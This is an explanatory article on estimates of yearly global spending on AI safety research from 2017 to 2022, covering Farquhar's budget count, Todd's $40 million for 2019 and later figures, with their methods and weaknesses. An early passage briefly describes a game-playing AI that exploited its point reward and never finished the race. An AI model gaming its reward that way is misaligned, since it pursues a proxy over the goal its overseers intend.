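# Estimates of global annual spending on AI safety research, 2017 to 2022

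## What the estimates measure, and the figures in brief

In these estimates, AI safety research means work explicitly aimed at preventing catastrophic or existential harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Existential harm is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2017, at least five people have estimated annual global spending on this work. Four of them gave headline figures, which range from about $9 million for 2017 to about $50 million for 2020. The fifth added up grants year by year, and his total for 2023 is well above $50 million. The figures don't form a single series, because the estimators counted different kinds of money and defined AI safety slightly differently.

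The estimates mattered mostly to people deciding where to donate or work. They wanted to know whether AI safety was neglected, meaning that it received few resources relative to its importance, because a donation should go further where few others give. Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, a guide for donors, uses figures for 2014, 2017 and 2019 in this way. Robert Wiblin's profile of the problem for the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists $10 million of annual funding alongside a neglectedness score of 8 out of 12.

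### The work

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a charity evaluator's overview for philanthropists, describes the technical part of the field as research on making advanced AI systems robust, predictable and aligned with the goals people intend for them. Giving What We Can offers an example in which OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, expecting it to learn to finish the race quickly. Instead, the program hit the same target over and over and never crossed the finish line. Safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure in a system powerful enough to do real damage.

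The rest of the field works on strategy, policy and advocacy. This work deals with how governments and companies should handle AI, and what happens if several of them race to build it. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* links the funder's grants for this work to "transformative AI". Giving What We Can defines that term as AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

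AI safety was a small field throughout this period. Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Global Priorities Project, made the earliest of the five estimates in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post first published on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. He found that two organisations did almost all the work in 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and that together they spent $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme, but the largest research group, MIRI's, had only seven research fellows. Benjamin Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, roughly two-thirds of them on technical research. His 90% confidence interval for the total ran from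 around 100 people to around 1,500.

Whether a project counts as AI safety research in these estimates depends on its purpose. Suppose two computer scientists study how to verify that a program will behave as intended, one because she fears a future superintelligence and the other because he wants safer aircraft software. Only her work counts, even if his proves more useful. Farquhar left out near-term AI policy and people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Hilton likewise left out AI ethics and the broader safety of everyday AI products. The estimates therefore exclude money spent on, for example, reducing bias in hiring software.

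### Who paid

Most of the identifiable grants came from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The largest of these donors was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016. Its grants in 2017 included $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington.

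A few other rich individuals were also important. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed the money on to researchers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave first through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and from 2019 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His grantmaking rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety, largely because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen sharply. People who had grown rich on cryptocurrency also gave to MIRI in 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from many people, increasingly supported individuals. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, entered the field in 2022 and collapsed with the exchange that November.

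AI companies paid for safety research by employing the people who did it. In 2016 these were a few researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it also employed safety researchers. Companies pay far more per researcher than nonprofits do, and Farquhar warned that when someone moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI, their cost in his figures rose about tenfold, whether or not they got more done.

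Universities are harder to classify, because they both fund research and receive funding for it. The Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI belongs to Berkeley, but donors supplied much of the money these centres spent on AI safety. Governments contributed mostly indirectly, through the ordinary science budgets that pay for doctoral students and university laboratories.

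### Why there was no official figure

No government or statistical agency appears to have tracked AI safety as a category of spending in these years, and none of the five estimates rests on an official series. This is largely because of the boundary just described. Research statistics usually classify spending by discipline or by the kind of institution that spends the money. A grant for work on reinforcement learning counts as computer science, whether or not the grant holder hopes to prevent a catastrophe. Farquhar said he left out mainstream computer science altogether because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to obtain.

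Company accounts are little help in estimating spending on safety research. Hilton found a single large total for DeepMind's expenses in 2020, and expected most of it to go towards making AI more capable. He noted that the company also did safety work, but he had no way to separate the spending on each.

The estimators therefore built their figures from what they could find: organisations' budgets, Open Philanthropy's public grants database, and conversations with people in the field. Every step required judgement, and people in the field disagreed about what to count. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP...*, Andrew Critch used Farquhar's database to argue that the world should spend more on such research, but he called Farquhar's definition of the relevant research "much more liberal" than his own. Applying a stricter definition to the same database would have produced a smaller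 figure.

### Five terms

An *award* is the full sum that a funder commits to a grant, recorded on the date of the decision. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI counts as a $30 million award in 2017, regardless of how much OpenAI spent that year.

*Spending* is money used in a given year to do the work, regardless of when the funder awarded it. The Future of Life Institute awarded a round of research grants in 2015, but Farquhar assumed that the researchers spent none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. Counting awards instead of spending can greatly change a year's total, since the OpenAI award alone is nearly three times Farquhar's forecast of the entire field's spending in 2017.

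A *multi-year grant* is one that the funder records once and the recipient spends over several years. For example, the $55 million grant for CSET comes to $11 million a year if spread evenly over five years.

*Regranting* happens when one funder gives money to another, which passes it on. Musk's $10 million went to the Future of Life Institute and from there to research groups, so adding his gift to the institute's own grants would count the same money twice. Musk and Open Philanthropy also funded an AI strategy centre at the Future of Humanity Institute through the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar counted that money once, under the organisation that did the work, but acknowledged that there was enough regranting in the field that he might have missed other cases.

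A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year, so two researchers who each spend half their time on safety count as one FTE. The unit is useful mainly for companies, where safety work may be only part of someone's job. For example, Farquhar estimated that Google DeepMind had between three and four safety FTEs at the end of 2016.

### The headline figures

Two of the remaining estimates come from 80,000 Hours. Benjamin Todd's *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) covers every cause the movement funds and gives AI one line among ten. Hilton's estimate is in the introduction to AI risk already mentioned. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a range in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and Stephen McAleese later added up grants year by year.

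| Estimate | Published | Year covered | Figure | Money counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar | February 2017 | 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million, often quoted as $9 million | Spending by organisations and company teams explicitly working on AI safety |
| Todd | August 2021 | 2019 | $40 million | Grants and donations from effective altruism donors only |
| Ord | 2020 | 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Spending on reducing risk from AI |
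| Hilton | August 2022 | 2020 | Around $50 million | Spending on reducing the worst risks from AI |
| McAleese | 2023, updated January 2025 | Year by year, to 2024 | An average rise of about $13 million a year | Grants from the major AI safety funders |

For the first row, the forecast total printed in Farquhar's post is $10.5 million. Wiblin gives $9 million for the same year in his text and $10 million in his summary table, while Giving What We Can has "nearly $10 million". These figures probably all come from versions of Farquhar's count. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, which Farquhar called "a very loose guess".

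Publication dates can also mislead. Todd worked out his figures in early 2020 and adjusted them slightly before publishing them in August 2021, so his $40 million for 2019 reflects what someone could know just after that year ended. Hilton published two and a half years after Todd made his calculations, but his estimate is for the following year, 2020.

The year 2020 has two estimates, and 2017 and 2019 have one each, but 2018 and 2021 seem to have had none at the time. Farquhar wrote in early 2017 that it was too early to say much about 2018, except that several academic grants would end that year and might leave a "funding cliff". Todd averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, so his 2019 figure partly reflects grants from 2018, but he gave no separate total for 2018.

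The gap at 2021 is more of a problem because the field was changing fast. Tallinn's giving jumped that year, and the *Timeline of AI safety* records the arrival of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center and the rapid growth of Redwood Research, another safety laboratory. The only figures for 2021 and 2022 are those McAleese later assembled from grant records, and the 2022 total depends partly on how many of the FTX Future Fund's promised grants were paid out.

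## Farquhar's 2017 count of organisations' budgets

Most of the figures quoted for 2017 seem to come from Seb Farquhar's count. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Farquhar worked, published it on 1 February 2017, and he revised it on 7 February after comments from a colleague, Owen Cotton-Barratt. It's often called the AI Impacts estimate because AI Impacts, a small research group, reposted it on 20 February. The Future of Life Institute, one of the funders in the data, paid for the research project behind the post.

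Farquhar mainly wanted to show how the field divided its money between kinds of work, and where it might have blind spots, rather than to estimate a world total. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an article based on an interview with Cotton-Barratt later that year, drew on the post to report Farquhar's view that strategy, outreach and policy work had fallen behind the growth of the field as a whole.

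### How he counted

Farquhar first listed projects that the people running them described as AI safety work, or that others in the field pointed out to him. The work had to aim explicitly at reducing existential risk from machine superintelligence. He then looked for each project's budget. If an organisation worked on safety only part of the time, he used its mix of projects to estimate how much of its budget to count.

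The budget figures varied a lot in quality. MIRI published its own in a fundraising post. Farquhar based the Future of Humanity Institute's figure on a conversation and guessed the figure for a new group at Yale studying the global politics of AI.

Farquhar tried to count money in the year people did the work, whatever the date on the grant. This mattered most for the Future of Life Institute's first grant round. The institute announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Farquhar assumed that the teams spent none of this in 2015, the year of the awards, because money usually takes several months to get through a university's bureaucracy. His schedule assigns 37% of a grant to 2016, 31% to 2017 and 32% to later years. For the full $7 million, that gives about $2.6 million for 2016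 and $2.2 million for 2017. Farquhar took the percentages from aggregate data and warned that they would be wrong for individual grants.

Companies didn't publish safety budgets, so Farquhar estimated them from headcounts. He asked some company researchers, and some people outside the companies, how much time each researcher spent on safety. He then multiplied the number of full-time equivalents by $300,000, which was meant to cover overheads and computing as well as pay. This gave $450,000 a year for OpenAI, which had 1.5 full-time equivalents, and $150,000 for Google Brain, which had 0.5.

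### The series

Farquhar's table of spending by field, in millions of dollars, runs as follows:

| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
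| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | to be determined |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The total nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. In 2015 MIRI and the companies each added $0.7 million, which was almost all of the growth. In 2016 the largest increase came from university research, which rose from nothing to $1.22 million, mostly because the Future of Life Institute's grantees had started work. Companies added another $0.9 million.

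Three groups account for nearly 60% of the $9.09 million total. MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million in 2016, and Farquhar expected it to spend $2 million in 2017, plus a little from a Future of Life Institute grant. He put DeepMind at $1.5 million for 2017 and the Future of Humanity Institute at $1.8 million, including the AI strategy centre it hosted. Most of the university projects cost less than $100,000 a year each, so a mistake about any one of them would barely change the total.

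Farquhar's 2016 figure for DeepMind looks too high by his own method. He entered $1 million, enough to fund just over three researchers for a full year at $300,000 each. DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, but Farquhar noted that most had only just arrived. If the team averaged one or two people over the year, it cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the field's total for 2016 was closer to $6 million than to $6.56 million.

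Farquhar also seems to have counted a small part of MIRI's budget twice, by listing its overall budget and then adding its Future of Life Institute grant as a separate item. This brought the nonprofit row to $1.84 million for 2016, but MIRI later reported spending $1.73 million in total that year. The overlap is only about $0.1 million, but it is an example of the regranting problem Farquhar had warned about.

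Farquhar also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows growth of about 60%. He wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, but gave budgets for only 45 programmes at just over 30 institutions. The labels on the ethics and outreach rows appear to be swapped. The two largest new items outside technical research and strategy were ethics programmes at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, at half a million dollars each, which fit the $1.10 million in the outreach row. None of this changes the totals, but anyone using the breakdown should probably swap those two labels.

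### Nine million or ten and a half

The post contains two totals for 2017, $9.09 million at the foot of the table and $10.5 million in the heading above the 2017 pie chart. The headings for 2014, 2015 and 2016 match the table exactly.

Much of the difference probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that offers rationality training and had some support from AI safety funders. CFAR hadn't published its finances for 2017, so Farquhar marked its row in the table "tbd". He assumed for the pie charts only that it would spend $1 million, up from $920,000 in 2015. Adding that $1 million to the table's total gives $10.09 million.

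This leaves about $0.4 million unexplained in the post. Farquhar revised the post a week after publishing it, so the heading may be left over from an earlier set of figures, but that is a guess.

Writers who give the figure as $9 million are correctly quoting Farquhar's total without CFAR. Critch reached about $9 million by adding up Farquhar's database himself. He counted $5 million for technical research across 24 projects (median budget $100,000) and $4 million for related work across 20 projects (median $57,000). He described the $9 million as what humanity was "currently" spending, although the nearest total in Farquhar's series is the forecast for 2017. The total for 2016, the last completed year, was $6.56 million.

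Whether CFAR belongs in the count depends on how much of its training served AI safety. Farquhar thought that $1 million was probably too low for its spending and that it might account for more than 10% of the field. CFAR mainly taught people how to reason, so the lower total, which excludes it, is easier to defend as an estimate of research spending. The total with CFAR included is more suitable for estimating what the whole AI safety community cost to run.

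### What the count captures and what it misses

Counting spending rather than donations kept the figures close to the amount of work being done. MIRI, for example, raised $5.8 million in 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency, but spent just under $2.1 million. Counting donations would have made MIRI look almost three times as active as it was.

Farquhar also included companies, which a tally of grants would mostly miss. They account for $2.1 million of his 2017 forecast, or nearly a quarter. The company figure is the weakest part of the data because it rests on conversations and a single assumed cost per researcher. But leaving companies out would have counted their spending as zero, which was certainly wrong.

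Farquhar deliberately left out relevant work that people did for reasons other than existential risk, and this is the count's largest omission. He thought that people who explicitly saw themselves as working on AI safety were covered "moderately-well" in the data.

Farquhar also left out some money that he knew was coming, including funding for a new centre planned by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Future of Life Institute's second round of grants. The MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million centre, but its plans were still unspecified, so he mentioned only that it might soften the drop in academic funding he feared for 2018. Counted in full, it would have far outweighed the rest of his figures. Critch welcomed the MIT initiative but didn't consider it alignment research.

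Counting budgets understates the work done at organisations that rely on volunteers or low-paid staff, as several of the new strategy groups did. Conversely, when researchers move from nonprofits to better-paid company jobs, measured spending rises even if the amount of work doesn't. Farquhar pointed out that several key researchers had made this move before 2017, so part of the growth in his series comes from higher salaries.

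### How the forecast held up

Farquhar made the forecast at the start of 2017. No one appears to have repeated his count after the year ended, but some of its figures can be checked.

MIRI's figure is the easiest to check. The nonprofit row in Farquhar's table, $2.08 million for 2017, is entirely MIRI, since he knew of no other nonprofit doing technical research. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) put its total spending at almost the same amount, just below $2.1 million. But Farquhar took his figure from MIRI's plans, and MIRI had projected in 2016 that it would spend $2 million to $2.2 million the following year, so the match mostly shows that MIRI spent about what it had planned.

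Even MIRI's own projection of its spending changed during the year. In April it raised the projection to between $2.1 million and $2.5 million, but by its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) expected to spend only about $1.9 million, because more researchers had left than it had planned for. An outsider's forecast for dozens of organisations should therefore have a wide margin of error.

OpenAI is harder to check because its accounts don't separate safety from everything else. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the organisation's US tax filings, OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016 and $28.7 million in 2017. Farquhar put its safety spending at $0.45 million in both years, which was 4% of the total in 2016 and 1.6% in 2017. If safety had kept its 4% share, OpenAI would have spent about $1.1 million on it in 2017, about $0.7 million more than Farquhar forecast. There is no direct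 evidence that it did, but Farquhar assumed that a safety team inside a fast-growing laboratory wouldn't grow, which seems unlikely.

The same filings cast doubt on the figure of $300,000 per researcher. In 2017 OpenAI paid six of its technical staff more than $400,000 each, and two of them more than $700,000, before overheads or computing. The filings list only officers and the best-paid employees, so a typical researcher surely cost less, but $300,000 still looks low as the full cost of a researcher at a leading laboratory. Doubling it would add $2.1 million to the 2017 forecast, more than any other single correction considered here.

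The universities are where the forecast is most exposed. Farquhar expected the field's spending to rise by about $2.5 million between 2016 and 2017, and four academic programmes account for $2 million of new spending:

- The Future of Humanity Institute, apart from its AI strategy centre, was to grow from $0.7 million to $1.3 million.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was to grow from $0.05 million to $0.5 million.
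- The Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge was to grow by the same amount.
- A new ethics programme at Carnegie Mellon, about which Farquhar had few details, was to start at $0.5 million.

Growth at all four programmes depended on how fast the universities could hire. Farquhar hadn't interviewed the centres about this, and he warned that slow hiring would hold back spending across the field. New academic centres often take a year or more to fill their posts, so this part of the forecast was more likely to be too high than too low. If the four programmes had grown only half as much as expected, the total would have been about $8.1 million instead of $9.09 million.

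Correcting for slow hiring at universities would lower the total by about $1 million, including CFAR would raise it by about the same amount, and higher company costs could add about $2 million. Actual spending in 2017, on Farquhar's definition of the field, was therefore probably between $8 million and $13 million. This range is a rough calculation from his entries, and it would be higher if he had missed a large project. It suggests that the choice between $9 million and $10.5 million matters less than how much a safety researcher at a company cost.

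## The 80,000 Hours estimate of $40 million for 2019

No one seems to have repeated Farquhar's count for later years. The figure that people usually quote for 2019, $40 million, comes from an article by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, on how the effective altruism movement divided its money and people between causes, and which causes were getting too little. He estimated that the movement gave $416 million a year, and that about 10% of this went to "potential risks from AI". AI was the movement's fourth-largest cause, just behind biosecurity and far behind global health, which received $185 million.

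Some later writers, including McAleese, date the article to 2020, when Todd made the estimates, but it was published in August 2021. The $40 million estimate is for 2019, so it does not reflect the funding growth of 2020 and 2021. In a companion post for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement by mid-2021, and that much of the recent growth had come in those two years.

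### Adding up the movement's money

Most of the $416 million came from Open Philanthropy. Todd took its public grants database, averaged the awards in each area over 2017 to 2019, and made some "minor adjustments" that he didn't list. He used an average because multi-year grants can make a single year misleading. This gave about $260 million a year. He then added the movement's other donors:

| Source of money | $ million a year |
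|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, average for 2017 to 2019 | about 260 |
| Other donors to charities that GiveWell recommends | 80 |
| Further donations that GiveWell thought its records missed | 20 |
| Other longtermist and meta donors | 30 |
| Other animal welfare donors | 23 |
| Other global health donors | 5 |
| Near-term climate change and mental health | 1 |
| Sum | about 419 |

The sum is slightly higher than Todd's $416 million, probably because he rounded some of the parts.

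The AI figure includes only money from Open Philanthropy and the "longtermist and meta" donors. Longtermist donors give mainly to protect the long-run future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Meta donors fund work to build the movement and research into which causes deserve priority. Todd reached $30 million for these two groups by roughly adding up the medium-sized donors he knew about and "rounding up a bit". He didn't name these donors, but in his companion post he mentions the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, as sources of the movement's money.

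He then divided the $30 million between causes according to his impressions. He called the figure "especially uncertain" and said he hadn't spent long on it because it seemed small compared with Open Philanthropy's giving. That is reasonable for estimating the $416 million total, of which $30 million is 7%. The uncertainty matters more to someone using the AI estimate alone, because $30 million is equal to three-quarters of that $40 million estimate.

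### How much of the $40 million is guesswork

Todd didn't publish a breakdown of the $30 million, but Open Philanthropy's published grants put a rough limit on how much of it went to AI.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) lists the $30 million grant to OpenAI under the funder's AI risk programme. Open Philanthropy also counted its grant for CSET under AI risk, and the *Timeline of AI safety* puts that grant at $55 million. The two grants total $85 million, an average of about $28 million a year over three years. Adding the $3.75 million that MIRI received in 2017 brings the average to just under $30 million.

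That leaves a little over $10 million a year for all of Open Philanthropy's other AI grants and for every other donor. Those grants included further support for MIRI, money for the research nonprofit Ought, and fellowships for AI researchers. The guessed donors therefore probably account for less than $10 million of the $40 million. This could be wrong mainly if Todd's unlisted adjustments reduced one of the big awards, for example by assigning part of the CSET grant to another cause.

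A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. The longtermist and meta causes in Todd's table received about $120 million, a third of which ($40 million) went to AI. If the smaller donors had divided their money in the same proportions as everyone else, AI would have received $10 million of their $30 million.

Assuming AI did receive the full $10 million, the AI figure would fall to $35 million if the smaller donors gave half as much as Todd thought, and rise to $50 million if they gave twice as much. Either error would be tolerable in an estimate this rough. The $40 million estimate depends much more on how Todd treated two large awards than on his guess about the smaller donors.

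*Historical EA funding data*, a spreadsheet of the movement's public grants first published in 2022, leaves out donors without public records rather than guessing how much they gave. When a reader asked why its 2019 figure differed so much from Todd's, its compiler replied that Todd seemed to have included every grant in Open Philanthropy's database, even for causes such as criminal justice reform, and had added "best guess" amounts for undocumented donors. Of these two differences, only the guessed amounts affect the AI figure. The spreadsheet's summary groups AI with other catastrophic risks, so it can't be used to check the $40 million directly.

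Todd described the figures as "extremely rough estimates", said he hadn't checked them with the people involved, and asked for someone to do the job more thoroughly. In the companion post, where the same annual total appears as $420 million, he said he had estimated most of the numbers off the top of his head and asked readers to treat the post "more like notes from a podcast than a carefully researched article".

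### Why it isn't a world total

Todd counted only donors who gave explicitly in the name of effective altruism, which he admitted was "a very vague boundary". Otherwise, he explained, he might have had to include billions of dollars that other people spent on global health, pandemic prevention and climate change. He left out the Gates Foundation, for example, although it funds work that many effective altruists admire.

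For AI, this rule leaves out funders of safety research who didn't identify with the movement, as well as universities' own money and government grants. The $40 million also excludes company spending, such as DeepMind's spending on a safety team, because Todd was counting donations. Company spending made up nearly a quarter of Farquhar's total for 2017, and it had probably grown by 2019.

McAleese's summary of earlier work is unclear on this point. He lists Todd's article among past estimates of annual AI safety spending and reports that the movement spent about $40 million "globally" in 2019. That is accurate if "globally" means only that the movement's money could go to any country. But this figure directly follows Farquhar's $9 million for 2017, so a reader could easily conclude that world spending more than quadrupled in two years.

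The two figures don't support that conclusion, because Farquhar counted what organisations and company teams would spend, while Todd counted what one group of donors gave. Their periods also overlap. Todd's average for Open Philanthropy starts in 2017, the year of Farquhar's forecast, and includes the OpenAI award, which Open Philanthropy published in March 2017, a month after Farquhar's post. So a large part of the apparent growth between 2017 and 2019 comes from money that Open Philanthropy had already committed in 2017.

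Mistaking the movement's spending for the world's is understandable, and it causes a smaller error for AI safety than for other causes. Governments and other charities spend vastly more on global health than the movement's $185 million, but the movement's donors supplied most of the identifiable grants for AI safety. A commenter on Todd's article argued that global health also has a huge workforce outside the movement that already wants roughly what effective altruists want, whereas most outsiders who work on AI don't share the movement's view of what matters. The $40 million is therefore a fair approximation of worldwide donations to AI safety around 2019, but a poor one of total spending, mainly because it leaves out spending by companies.

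### The $83 million that includes people's time

Todd's article also gives a larger figure for AI, $83 million, which adds $43 million to the $40 million of donations. The $43 million is his valuation of a year's work by about 430 people, at $100,000 each. The total is easy to mistake for a revised estimate of spending.

The 430 comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, which estimated that the movement had about 2,315 highly engaged members, assuming that around 40% of them had filled in the survey. The survey also asked people which problems they were working on, and AI received 18% of the answers from the most engaged group. Applying that share to all 2,315 members gives a little over 400 people. Todd's table has 430, probably because he had to guess how the survey's categories matched his own.

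In October 2021 Todd corrected a mistake in this part of the article. He had written that about 2,300 people rated their engagement at 5 out of 5, but the number included everyone who answered 4 or 5. He didn't change the tables, so the heading above the 430 still calls these people "5-engaged". The correction hardly affects the 430. Todd had applied the 18% from people who answered 5 to a group that also included the 4s, but he had already checked the answers from both groups together and found them very similar.

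A better reason to doubt the 430 as a count of AI safety workers is that people could name several problems they were working on, and Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. The result therefore measures how the movement divided its attention, not how many people had full-time jobs in the field. Many of these people may also have been students or early in their careers. Todd's companion post cites the following year's survey, in which about twice as many members were concentrating on building skills and connections as on immediate impact. Hilton's later estimate of about 300 people working directly on the problem worldwide is lower than Todd's figure for the movement alone.

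The $100,000 is even less certain. Todd described it as a total guess at the average value of a year's work over a career, and warned that it "could easily be off by a factor of 10". Todd was estimating what someone's work was worth to the cause, whether or not anyone paid for it, whereas Farquhar's $300,000 for a company researcher was an estimate of what the company paid to employ that person.

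For this reason, the $83 million can't be used as an estimate of spending. Suppose a donor gives MIRI $100,000 to pay the salary of a researcher who belongs to the effective altruism movement. Todd's method counts the donation and the researcher's year of work as $100,000 each, although only $100,000 was spent. The method also counts $100,000 for a member of the movement on DeepMind's safety team, whatever DeepMind pays her, but nothing for a colleague outside the movement.

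Adding money and labour makes more sense for Todd's own question. A movement that wants to do more about AI can donate to work on it or persuade its members to do that work, so counting only donations would leave out the labour. The difference is clearest in global health, which received 44% of the money but had only 6% of the most engaged members working on it.

Readers' objections to the article were mostly about the value of labour, and none seems to have disputed the $40 million. One commenter thought a year of work was worth closer to $400,000, because the movement was shorter of talented people than of money. He guessed that more than 20 of the people working directly on the movement's causes could each make over $10 million a year if they took jobs to earn money for donations instead. The table below applies his $400,000 figure, and Todd's own factor of ten in each direction, to the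 430 people working on AI. The last column makes the same change for every cause and gives AI's share of the movement's combined money and labour.

| Value of a year's work | Labour on AI | Labour plus donations | AI's share of the movement's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4 million | $44 million | 10% |
| $100,000 (Todd) | $43 million | $83 million | 13% |
| $400,000 (commenter) | $172 million | $212 million | 16% |
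| $1 million | $430 million | $470 million | 17% |

The dollar total changes more than tenfold, from $44 million to $470 million, so the $83 million means very little as an amount of money. AI's share of the movement's resources changes only from 10% to 17%, because a higher value for labour raises the total for every cause. Another commenter wanted to halve the labour that Todd credited to movement building, since much of it came from part-time volunteers. This would raise AI's share by only about one percentage point.

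Todd needed the share to compare it with a 2020 survey of people who helped to lead the movement, who thought on average that AI should get 28% of its resources. AI's share was well below that at every value in the table, so his conclusion that the movement's leaders wanted much more for AI doesn't depend on the $100,000 figure. In reply to the commenter who suggested $400,000, Todd agreed that the value of labour was very uncertain and added that a few exceptional people had a large effect on the average. He said he mostly preferred to look at the funding and the percentage of people separately.

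## Two figures for 2020, and the comparison with spending on AI development

Todd's $40 million is for 2019, and there are two estimates for 2020. McAleese's list of earlier estimates reports that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million in 2020. The book came out in March 2020, so Ord can't have measured the full year's spending, and his range is a forecast. Almost four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord estimated that the risks had had about five years to change since he wrote the book, because an author finishes a book long before publication. He was therefore probably working from what people knew in early 2019.

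The range is also very wide. At $10 million, the field would hardly have grown since Farquhar's forecast for 2017, and at $50 million it would have grown about fivefold. Todd's $40 million makes the lower half of the range look doubtful, although it counts grants rather than spending. Ord's point in the book was only that people spend billions of dollars making AI more capable and tens of millions making it safe. His range supports that, but we can't tell from it whether spending rose or fell between 2019 and 2020.

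Ord's best-known comparison, that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on preventing existential risk, is a separate claim. It covers every existential risk, including pandemics and nuclear war. The ice cream market was worth about $60 billion in 2018, more than a thousand times the top of Ord's range for AI safety spending.

### Hilton's $50 million

Hilton's 80,000 Hours profile gives a single figure for 2020, around $50 million. He explained how he estimated the number of people in the field and spending on AI capabilities, but it is much less clear where the $50 million came from. It matches the top of Ord's range, so he may have taken it from there, though that is a guess.

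The figure is compatible with Todd's. If companies still accounted for 23% of spending, as in Farquhar's 2017 forecast, and donors supplied the rest, Todd's $40 million of donations would imply total spending of about $52 million. But Todd's figure includes large multi-year awards, so the close match may be a coincidence.

Dividing the money by the number of people is a better test. Hilton based his figure of about 300 people on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. For each organisation, he judged what proportion of the listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He warned that the database might miss some people, count others twice and include some who had left. When a reader asked why the number was so low, he replied that his definition was strict, and that he hadn't counted people still training for the field or the time he had spent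 writing the profile.

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, later raised the figure to 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

The $50 million comes to about $167,000 per person for 300 people, or $125,000 for 400. Either is a believable full cost per worker, including office space, support staff and computing. For example, if a quarter of the 300 worked at companies and cost $300,000 each, which is Farquhar's figure, and the rest cost $120,000 each, the average would be $165,000.

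But the spending estimate is for 2020, and the head counts are for 2022 and 2023, after several new organisations had started. If only 200 people worked in the field in 2020, each cost $250,000 on average, which seems high for a field with so many people at nonprofits and universities. That would suggest either that Hilton's total is a little too high or that company researchers cost more than Farquhar assumed.

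The test can't show much more than this because the head count is so uncertain. At $167,000 each, the 100 to 1,500 people in Hilton's original interval would have cost from $17 million to $250 million.

### Twenty times or a hundred times

Hilton compared the $50 million with what companies and governments spent on making AI more capable. He started from DeepMind's expenses in 2020, about £1 billion, and guessed that DeepMind accounted for about 10% of such spending worldwide, which gives £10 billion. He used the whole AI sector's revenue in 2021, about $340 billion, as an upper bound. He concluded that annual capabilities spending was between $1 billion and $340 billion.

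The low end of this range, $1 billion, is too low for the whole world, because DeepMind alone spent about $1.3 billion, most of it probably on capabilities. The high end, $340 billion, is a poor measure of spending on AI development, because it is what customers paid for AI products and services, many of which did nothing to advance the technology. His middle figure of £10 billion (about $13 billion) is more useful than either, although it depends on the guessed 10%.

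Hilton then wrote that even $1 billion would be around 100 times the amount spent on reducing risks from AI, but it is only 20 times his own figure of $50 million. The table compares his three capabilities figures with his safety figure and with Farquhar's older count of $9 million.

| Capabilities spending | Multiple of $50 million | Multiple of $9 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (low end) | 20 | 111 |
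| About $13 billion (DeepMind's expenses times ten) | 260 | 1,400 |
| $340 billion (AI sector revenue) | 6,800 | 38,000 |

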